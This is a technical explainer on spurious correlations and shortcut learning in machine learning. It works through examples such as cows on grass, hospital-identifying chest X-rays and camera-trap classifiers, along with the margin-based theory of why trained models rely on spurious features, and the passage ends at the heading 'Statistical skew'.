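# Spurious correlations and overfitting: why a model that fits its training data can fail in a changed environment

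## Fitting the training data and failing in a changed environment

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Overfitting is the broader fault of fitting details of the training data that do not hold beyond it. Both can happen because developers don't write a model's rules by hand. They collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (often millions of numbers) until its outputs match those answers. Many different rules can match the same examples, and some of them fail badly when the environment changes, even though the task stays the same.

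The standard example uses photographs of cows and camels and goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. The tagger labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. Of two cows on a beach, it missed one and labeled the other only "mammal". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment. If most cow pictures come from green pastures and most camel pictures from deserts, a network can get a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones.

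### Fifty cows and fifty camels

Suppose the training data consists of 100 photographs, each with a label (the right answer, "cow" or "camel"):

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 45 | 5 |
| Camels | 5 | 45 |

The animal's shape is the core feature, meaning it determines the right answer in every environment of interest. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the right answer in these photographs but not in every environment of interest. A model that outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand has learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on a spurious feature, and it gets 90 of the 100 photographs right.

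Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong an answer is, ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, this average is the error rate, which is 10% for the background rule. (In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for that count.) Only the error matters in this formula, not whether a rule uses backgrounds or shapes. A perfect shape rule would therefore score better than the background rule, but one that misclassifies 12 blurred or half-hidden animals would score worse, by two photographs. Training can also favour the background for other reasons, mostly to do with how easy it is to learn.

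Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, the spurious feature points to the correct label. In the minority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, it points to the wrong label, so the background rule gets all ten of those photographs wrong. Its worst-group error, which is the error rate on the group with the most errors relative to its size, is therefore 100%, while its average error is 10%.

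A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it handles later. The simplest kind changes only the proportions of the groups. If 90% of the cows in the new data stand on sand and 90% of the camels on grass, the background rule falls from 90% right to 10% right, because its accuracy equals the share of photographs that show cows on grass or camels on sand. A perfect shape rule is unaffected.

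If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the data and the model's error rate on it is $e_g$, the average error is $\sum_g q_g e_g$ and the worst-group error is $\max_g e_g$. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the worst-group error is also the highest average error that any mixture of the same four groups could produce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this equivalence in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to consider a few groups instead of many possible future mixtures.

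### Why a random held-out test misses the fault

The usual safeguard against a bad rule is to train on a random part of the data and test on the rest. If 20 of the 100 photographs are held out, about 18 of them will show an animal on its usual background, so the background rule will again score about 90%. The generalisation gap, which is performance on the training data minus performance on new data, will be near zero. Collecting 10,000 more photographs from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same 90%. The rule fails on the roughly two minority photographs in the held-out sample, but the average score does not distinguish these failures from ordinary mistakes.

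Arjovsky and colleagues attribute part of the problem to shuffling the data. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a popular image-recognition benchmark, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers mixed them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This makes comparison easier, but it discards information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next.

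*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple example in which a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to classify these images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also work on new images from the same source. The network had learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category.

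A crossed test separates the rules by pairing the features so that the rules disagree. For the cows and camels, this means testing only on cows on sand and camels on grass, where the background rule scores 0% and a perfect shape rule scores 100%. The same idea works for other features, such as texture. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. The method's weakness is that someone has to suspect a feature before they can cross it with the label.

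When nobody knows which feature to cross, a cruder option is to test the model on data from a new source. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that automatically photograph passing animals. Its error was 19.06% on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and 41.04% on pictures from nine new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the higher error. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than twice the error at the familiar ones. Scenery far from the animal therefore can't be the whole explanation. Lighting, viewpoint and the background left inside the crop remain possible causes.

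### Two senses of overfitting

In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting noise in the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones, so a network could only memorise which label went with which picture. One standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but scored 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing would give. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on unseen inputs, so memorisation had not given them a common rule for new pictures.

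Memorised noise of this sort shows up as soon as anyone tests on fresh data from the same source. Reliance on a spurious feature may not show up until the source changes. The difference is easiest to see by putting four idealised rules for the cows and camels through the same tests:

| Rule | Training photographs | Fresh, same source | Proportions flipped | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
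| Background | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Background, plus the ten exceptions by heart | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Every photograph by heart, otherwise a guess | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third row shows both faults. The training score is perfect, even in the minority groups, and the score on fresh data is only ten points lower, a drop that a developer might well attribute to a little noise.

Real networks can end up near that third row. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network trained by ERM classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A rule that used only the background, plus memorised exceptions, would have scored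 zero in that group, so the network had presumably also learned something about the birds.

Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for rules that fail on new data from the same source as the training data. They call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on that new data but fails on data from a changed environment. Other researchers use "overfitting" for both, which matches the broad definition because in each case the model has fitted a detail that does not hold beyond its training data.

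### The same problem for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, rather than from a list of right answers. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as the current screen of a video game), chooses an action (a button press) and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, often written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible. Like a classifier, a policy can rely on spurious features, including where things are in the environment as well as how they look.

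A level is one generated instance of a game or task, with its own layout and appearance, and is roughly equivalent to a single photograph. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research in the field scored policies on the same environment they were trained in, which is like grading the cow classifier on its own 100 training photographs. A zero-shot test puts the policy in new conditions with no further training. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, policies are usually trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on new ones. New levels from the same generator are like new photographs from the same source, so testing on them is more likely to reveal that a policy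 has memorised its training levels than that it relies on a regularity common to every level the generator makes. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat tests on a different distribution of levels as a separate case.

### Names for the problem, and what "spurious" means

The oldest name for this kind of failure is "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the name in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) to an image classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer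 changed from "car" to "horse". Its test accuracy had been excellent because the test pictures had the tags too. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed the term "shortcut learning" to bring together failures that researchers had been studying separately under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift.

Researchers agree less on what makes a correlation spurious. Statisticians use a causal test, under which a correlation is spurious if changing one variable would not change the other, so that the link comes from chance or a common cause. For example, moving a cow from a pasture to a beach does not change what animal it is, so the correlation between background and animal is spurious. The main alternative test is stability. Arjovsky and colleagues count a correlation as spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If 80% of the cows stand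 on pasture in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference is evidence that the correlation between cows and pasture is spurious. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the stability test is appealing because the causal test needs a full description of how the data came about, which is rarely available.

The two tests can give different results. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable enough that the brightness of the night would be a fair predictor of the tide.

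The two tests usually agree, though, and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, offers a reason. In restaurant reviews, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with a positive verdict. Replacing "pizza" with another noun usually leaves the verdict unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Frequencies, such as how often people praise pizza, change between settings more readily than the meanings of words do. Eisenstein adds that applying either test requires some knowledge of the subject matter.

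Few researchers use the causal test. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal definition in 12. The most common concern was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data (44%), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%). Bell and Wang object that papers seldom specify which unseen data they mean. Almost any correlation would fail in some conceivable environment, so requiring correlations to generalise everywhere would make almost all of them spurious. The definitions of core and spurious features therefore include the qualification "of interest", and somebody has to decide which environments count. Somebody also has to decide what the task is. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and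 the bird the spurious one.

A narrower dispute is whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one label, as grass does with both cows and camels. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a perfect correlation can also be spurious, and this seems right. If all 50 cows in the training data stood on grass and all 50 camels on sand, the background would predict every training label but would fail on a cow at the beach.

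## How uniform training data makes two different rules look the same

The cow and camel photographs included ten exceptions. Without them, with all 50 cows on grass and all 50 camels on sand, the shape rule and the background rule give the same answer for every photograph. If $c(x)$ is the shape rule's answer and $s(x)$ the background rule's, then $c(x_i) = s(x_i) = y_i$ for every training example, and for any loss that compares answers with labels

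$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(c(x_i), y_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(s(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM minimises only the average training loss, which is the same for both rules, so it doesn't favour the shape rule. The two rules also score the same on a random held-out test. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. Here, the feature that determines the right answer is non-identifiable, because either feature would produce the same data.

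### Two worlds, one set of photographs

Suppose a zoologist labels the photographs by animal, writing 0 for a cow and 1 for a camel, while a geographer labels the same photographs by terrain, writing 0 for grass and 1 for sand. Since every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, their labels are identical. But for a new photograph of a cow on a beach, the correct label is 0 under the zoologist's rule and 1 under the geographer's.

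A training procedure that receives only the files will produce the same model in both worlds, so the model is wrong about the beach in one of them. Making the procedure random doesn't avoid this. If it yields a model that answers 0 for the beach with probability $p$, that answer is wrong with probability $1-p$ in the zoologist's world and $p$ in the geographer's. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

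The zoologist's reading seems obvious to a person who sees the word "cow", but the training procedure gets only the label 0. A tendency to favour shape therefore has to come from an assumption that a developer adds or from the learner's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to pick some rules over others that fit equally well. The biases of gradient descent and a preference for simple features are examples of inductive bias. Ye and colleagues connect this to the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem.

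It would be natural to think that a few exceptions solve the problem. They do let training tell the two rules apart by their error, but they don't reveal which rule will go on working. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with handwritten digits in two colours. The label agrees with the digit's shape in 75% of cases and with its colour in 85%. Two different histories lead to these figures:

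- In the shape world, shape determines the label, apart from 25% noise. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one batch of data and 90% in another.
- In the colour world, colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one batch and 70% in the other.

Once someone shuffles the two equal batches together, the worlds match exactly. Shape and colour both agree with the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of cases, and the other three combinations match as well. Lin and colleagues then tested several methods on new data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

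| Method | Test accuracy, shape world | Test accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the batches | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with the true batches | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relied on colour in both worlds because colour was the better predictor. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) has a bias towards shape, which happens to be correct in the first column, so it can look like a cure for spurious correlations if one sees only that column. The third method did well in both worlds because it was also given the batch each example came from, and the core feature is the one whose link with the label stayed the same across batches. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that when data from several environments are pooled without a record of which is which, another process with different core features could always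 have generated the same data.

### Where uniform data comes from

Some spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data, and others come from the collecting. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of waterbirds, which really are on water more often than landbirds are. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be a product of the sampling. In practice, uniform data arises in at least five ways:

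- One collection site. All the examples share its scenery and its routines. If a developer pools a few sites and some of them have many more positive cases, recognising the site becomes a way of predicting the label.
- One camera or scanner. Devices leave traces in their images, and so does the handling around them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol as sources of difference between tissue images from different medical centres.
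- One simulator setting. A developer fixes the lighting, the friction or the position of an object once, and every training episode inherits it, as with the coin that always sat at the end of the level in the game CoinRun.
- Selection of examples. People choose what to photograph and what to keep. Beery and colleagues note that human photographers favour well-lit, focused pictures with the subject in the centre.
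- A hidden common cause. Very sick patients are more likely to have pneumonia and also more likely to get their X-ray in bed, from a portable machine. The look of a portable X-ray then goes with the diagnosis although neither causes the other.

A feature can also be the same in every training example. If every picture comes from one camera, the camera's noise pattern can't predict the label, because it is the same for all labels. But the data don't show how a rule should behave when the noise changes, so two models can give the same answers on every picture from that camera and different answers on pictures from another camera.

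Medical images often show signs of treatment as well as disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a drain. A classifier that relies on drains would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Such classifiers are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In the paper's own test of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text, the scores were closer, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence of progress, since three of the five images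 the researchers inspected by eye had an unannotated drain.

### Animals at familiar and new locations

In the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, the classifier's error roughly doubled at new locations. They designed the study to change the location and as little else as possible. Its 57,868 images came from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Each location had its own mix of species, so the scenery helped predict the animal.

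More pictures from the same places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% when training used a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needed about 10,000 training examples to have the same error rate at new locations as it had with 500 examples at familiar ones, though the trend lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely. Accuracy at new locations was also about the same whether training used two locations or ten. The researchers expected the gap between familiar and new locations to narrow with far more than ten training locations, but did not test this. So adding a few more training locations may not be enough.

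The gap was smaller for detection, the task of drawing a box around the animal. The score fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones, and the two scores were nearly equal when the detector could use several frames of the same visit. The gap was plausibly smaller because the site is a good clue to the species but a much weaker clue to the animal's position in the frame.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

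Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. They trained one model on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and kept the Indiana images for testing.

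| Test images | AUC of the joint model |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is far above the score at either hospital because about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A model that can identify the hospital therefore gets most of the comparisons in the pooled test right without using any information from the lungs. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

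A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the source hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have been enough, because in a sample of NIH images nearly three quarters of the image regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Images from one hospital can also come from distinguishable sources. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The two departments had different pneumonia rates and scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only after looking through the images themselves.

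None of this proves that the pneumonia model used the hospital, and its AUC at Indiana was higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the models trained on one hospital each. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The rise is well supported, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins of its two figures overlap.

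### Whether newer models still have the problem

The closest modern parallel is in pathology, where developers now build on foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections and reused for many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them. All ten strongly encoded an image's medical centre, which was easier to predict from their internal representations than the tissue source or the type of cancer. When classifying cancers, the models tended to confuse images with those of other classes from the same centre, as one would expect if they were using the centre as a proxy for the disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust but none was fully robust.

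Recent results for chest X-rays are more mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of the same design as Zech's on the same NIH collection and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings that each pair of sites shared, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. The failure was in the cut-off score above which the model reports a finding. With cut-offs tuned at NIH, the model caught 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford cases well. The study doesn't isolate shortcuts as the cause, and a difference in patients or labelling could produce the same failure. In wildlife monitoring, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned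 Infrastructure* (2026) still describes new locations as a persistent problem and calls for testing at unseen sites before anyone relies on a model.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In the two-worlds argument, many rules fit the training data equally well, and something arbitrary may decide between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good held-out scores. They contrast this with structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. Zech's pooled data look like a structural case, because the hospital helped predict pneumonia there and a model that ignored it would have scored worse. The 50 cows on grass and 50 camels on sand are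 an underspecified case.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts reveal only this difference. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ give a rate of 0.2 per day. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 1.5% with the second. Someone who fits the early data will get one pair or the other depending on where the fitting procedure started.

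For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the network's starting parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then ran stress tests, which are tests under deliberately changed conditions:

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
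|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. The scores of ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

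The result that bears most directly on shortcuts comes from language, since pixelation is not a spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. A model could take a shortcut by matching "he" or "she" to an occupation by stereotype. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so high accuracy evidently didn't require the stronger stereotypes.

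The main later challenge concerns how much of the variation between seeds is real. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that seeds that did unusually well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Most of the variation on ordinary test data was therefore noise from the limited number of test images. With that noise removed, the standard deviation between ImageNet networks was only 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, so the differences under distribution shift were real, if modest. D'Amour and colleagues also attribute much of the variation they saw across patients' skin types to small samples. Sampling noise can't explain the pixelation result, though, because with ImageNet's 50,000 test images,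 independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, far below the 2.4 observed.

The table also shows that pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points. The differences between seeds are small by comparison, so most of the failure was common to all 50 networks and can't be explained by the seed. When two rules fit the training data equally well, varying the seed reveals this only if chance decides which rule a network learns. If the learner's bias favors the same shortcut every time, all 50 networks will learn it, and their agreement can be mistaken for reliability.

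## Why the cheapest fit to the data uses the spurious feature

If every network learns the same shortcut whatever its random seed, something other than chance must favor that shortcut. Researchers already had two explanations. The core feature may be too noisy to predict every label, so the spurious feature adds useful information, or the spurious feature may be easier for a network to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines tasks that neither explanation covers. In these tasks the core feature predicts every label, a simple linear rule can use it, and some training examples contradict the shortcut. A classifier could ignore the spurious feature and make no errors, but the trained classifiers still used it.

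One of their cases uses data on the height, weight, gender and habits of 1,892 people to distinguish lower from higher levels of obesity. A linear classifier trained on a random part of these data got every test case right and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. The researchers then selected training examples so that public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier was right for 99.5% of the test cases in which transport agreed with the label, but for only 57.2% of those in which it disagreed. The other features were still sufficient for a perfect score.

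A rule that uses transport and a rule that ignores it can both fit such training data without error. At least for linear classifiers, the size of the weights each rule needs determines which one the model learns.

### Margin and weight norm

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Let the label be $y = 1$ for a camel and $y = -1$ for a cow, and let the spurious feature be $x_{sp} = 1$ for sand and $x_{sp} = -1$ for grass. With core features $x_{core}$, the classifier computes

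$$h(x) = w_{core} \cdot x_{core} + w_{sp}\, x_{sp}$$

and answers "camel" if the result is positive and "cow" if it is negative. (A constant term is usual too, but it makes no difference here.)

The margin of an example is $y\,h(x)$. It is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin means that the features would have to change more before the answer did. Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten, without changing a single answer, so a margin means something only in relation to the size of the weights. The usual measure of that size is the norm $\|w\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

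$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, h(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. That distance is $1/\|w\|$, so this classifier fits the data with the smallest possible norm $\|w\|$.

ERM minimises only the training loss, but doing so by gradient descent introduces an inductive bias towards small norms, even without an explicit penalty on the norm. Gradient descent takes many small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the standard logistic loss keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm for a given margin.

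The simplest version of the cow and camel data gives no hint of trouble. Suppose every animal is equally clear, so that $x_{core} = y$. The majority examples then require $w_{core} + w_{sp} \ge 1$, and the minority examples require $w_{core} - w_{sp} \ge 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_{core} \ge 1$, so the cheapest solution is $w_{core} = 1$ and $w_{sp} = 0$. A single exception is enough for this result, however many majority photographs there are, because a repeated photograph only repeats a condition. (With no exceptions, only the first condition remains. The cheapest fit then gives both features a weight of ½, and flipping the background reduces the margin from 1 to 0.)

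So with a few exceptions in the data, the max-margin classifier should ignore the background, but real classifiers don't. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two things the four-point picture leaves out. Real examples are not all equally clear, which leads to what they call geometric skew, and real training stops after a finite time, which leads to statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Let $y\,x_{core}$ now measure how clearly the animal's shape shows. Suppose that the least clear animal among the 90 majority photographs scores 0.1, while the least clear among the ten exceptions scores 1. The difference is plausible because a larger group is more likely to contain a few very hard cases. The conditions become $0.1\,w_{core} + w_{sp} \ge 1$ for the hardest majority photograph and $w_{core} - w_{sp} \ge 1$ for the hardest exception. Two ways to meet them are:

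| Classifier | Core weight | Spurious weight | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheapest fit | 1.82 | 0.82 | 1.99 |

Both classifiers label all 100 photographs correctly. The first needs a core weight of 10 to give one obscure animal a margin of 1. The second gets most of that margin from the background and keeps just enough core weight to outweigh the background in the ten exceptions, so its norm is a fifth as large. But it fails when the backgrounds change. An animal with clarity $c$ on the opposite background has a margin of $1.82c - 0.82$, which is negative when $c$ is below 0.45. The new errors therefore include animals several times clearer than the hardest one in the training data.

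The comparison works for any number of core features. Let $w_{all}$ be the smallest-norm core weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and $w_{min}$ the smallest-norm core weights that do so for the minority examples alone. Let $r = \|w_{min}\| / \|w_{all}\|$, which is 0.1 in the example above. In a classifier with $w_{sp} = 1$, the spurious feature alone gives each majority example a margin of 1. It contributes $-1$ to each minority example, so the core weights have to contribute 2 there, and $2w_{min}$ is enough. (The full theorem also accounts for the requirement that these weights not push any majority example the wrong way.) The norm of this classifier is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{min}\|^2}$, which is far below $\|w_{all}\|$ when $r$ is small.

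This puts a floor under $w_{sp}$ in the cheapest fit. If $w_{sp}$ is below 1, the core weights have to contribute at least $1 - w_{sp}$ to every example, which takes a norm of at least $(1 - w_{sp})\|w_{all}\|$. That can't exceed the norm of the classifier just described, so

$$(1 - w_{sp})\,\|w_{all}\| \le \sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{min}\|^2}$$

When the norms are large enough for the 1 under the root to be negligible, $w_{sp}$ must be at least about $1 - 2r$. There is a ceiling as well. The core weights have to contribute $1 + w_{sp}$ to every minority example, which takes a norm of at least $(1 + w_{sp})\|w_{min}\|$, and this can't exceed $\|w_{all}\|$. Nagarajan and colleagues state the floor in a looser form, which gives

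$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

Suppose that fitting all the examples with core features takes 25 times the norm needed to fit the exceptions, so $r = 0.04$. Then $w_{sp}$ is at least $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Flipping the spurious feature of a majority example lowers its margin by $2w_{sp} \ge 1.2$, so a margin of 1 falls to $-0.2$ or lower. Examples that started with larger margins may still be classified correctly. The ceiling is 24 at $r = 0.04$, which is too high to be useful, but it forces $w_{sp}$ towards 0 as $r$ approaches 1.

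The bounds also explain why stronger correlations do more damage, since $\|w_{min}\|$ and $r$ shrink as the minority shrinks. Nagarajan and colleagues trained max-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They added a two-valued feature and varied how often it agreed with the label in the training data, from 50% to 100% of examples. Accuracy on test data in which the feature always disagreed with the label fell as agreement in training rose.

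This argument depends on larger sets of examples needing larger norms. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for digits and for CIFAR-10 but did not prove it, and they suspected that more data bring in rarer and harder examples. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) work out when that happens. The max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each group. If the features are normally distributed, the extremes keep moving outwards as a group grows: the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. A large majority group therefore reaches further towards the boundary than a small minority group with the same spread, and the boundary tilts. If the features are spread evenly over a fixed range, both groups soon reach the edge of that range, and the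 max-margin classifier converges to using only the core feature. An unequal number of examples therefore causes geometric skew only if the data have tails. The leading features of the Waterbirds images appear to have them, though Chaudhuri and colleagues judged this only from histograms.

For neural networks the argument is informal, since a network's margin has no agreed definition. Nagarajan and colleagues used the distance that the weights travel during training as a stand-in for the norm, and it too grew with the number of examples. They also built several image tasks in which the same reasoning predicts failure, some of them in places where few people would look for a spurious correlation:

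- They tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label, 99.9% of them bluish and 0.1% greenish. On greenish test images, a network's accuracy fell by 20 points or more. Subtracting the green channel from the blue leaves a copy of the picture in a bluish image and its negative in a greenish one. A rule that reads the animal from this difference works for almost all the training images and goes wrong when the sign reverses.
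- They gave each pixel in an extra image channel a slight link to the label, so that it agreed in 55% or 60% of the training images. The sum of hundreds of such pixels predicts the label almost perfectly. When the link reversed, accuracy fell to zero.
- They drew a line through one color channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by 27 points or more. When they erased the picture from that channel and left only the line, accuracy did not suffer, so the likely cause is that the weights that read the picture in that channel also picked up the line.

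### Statistical skew

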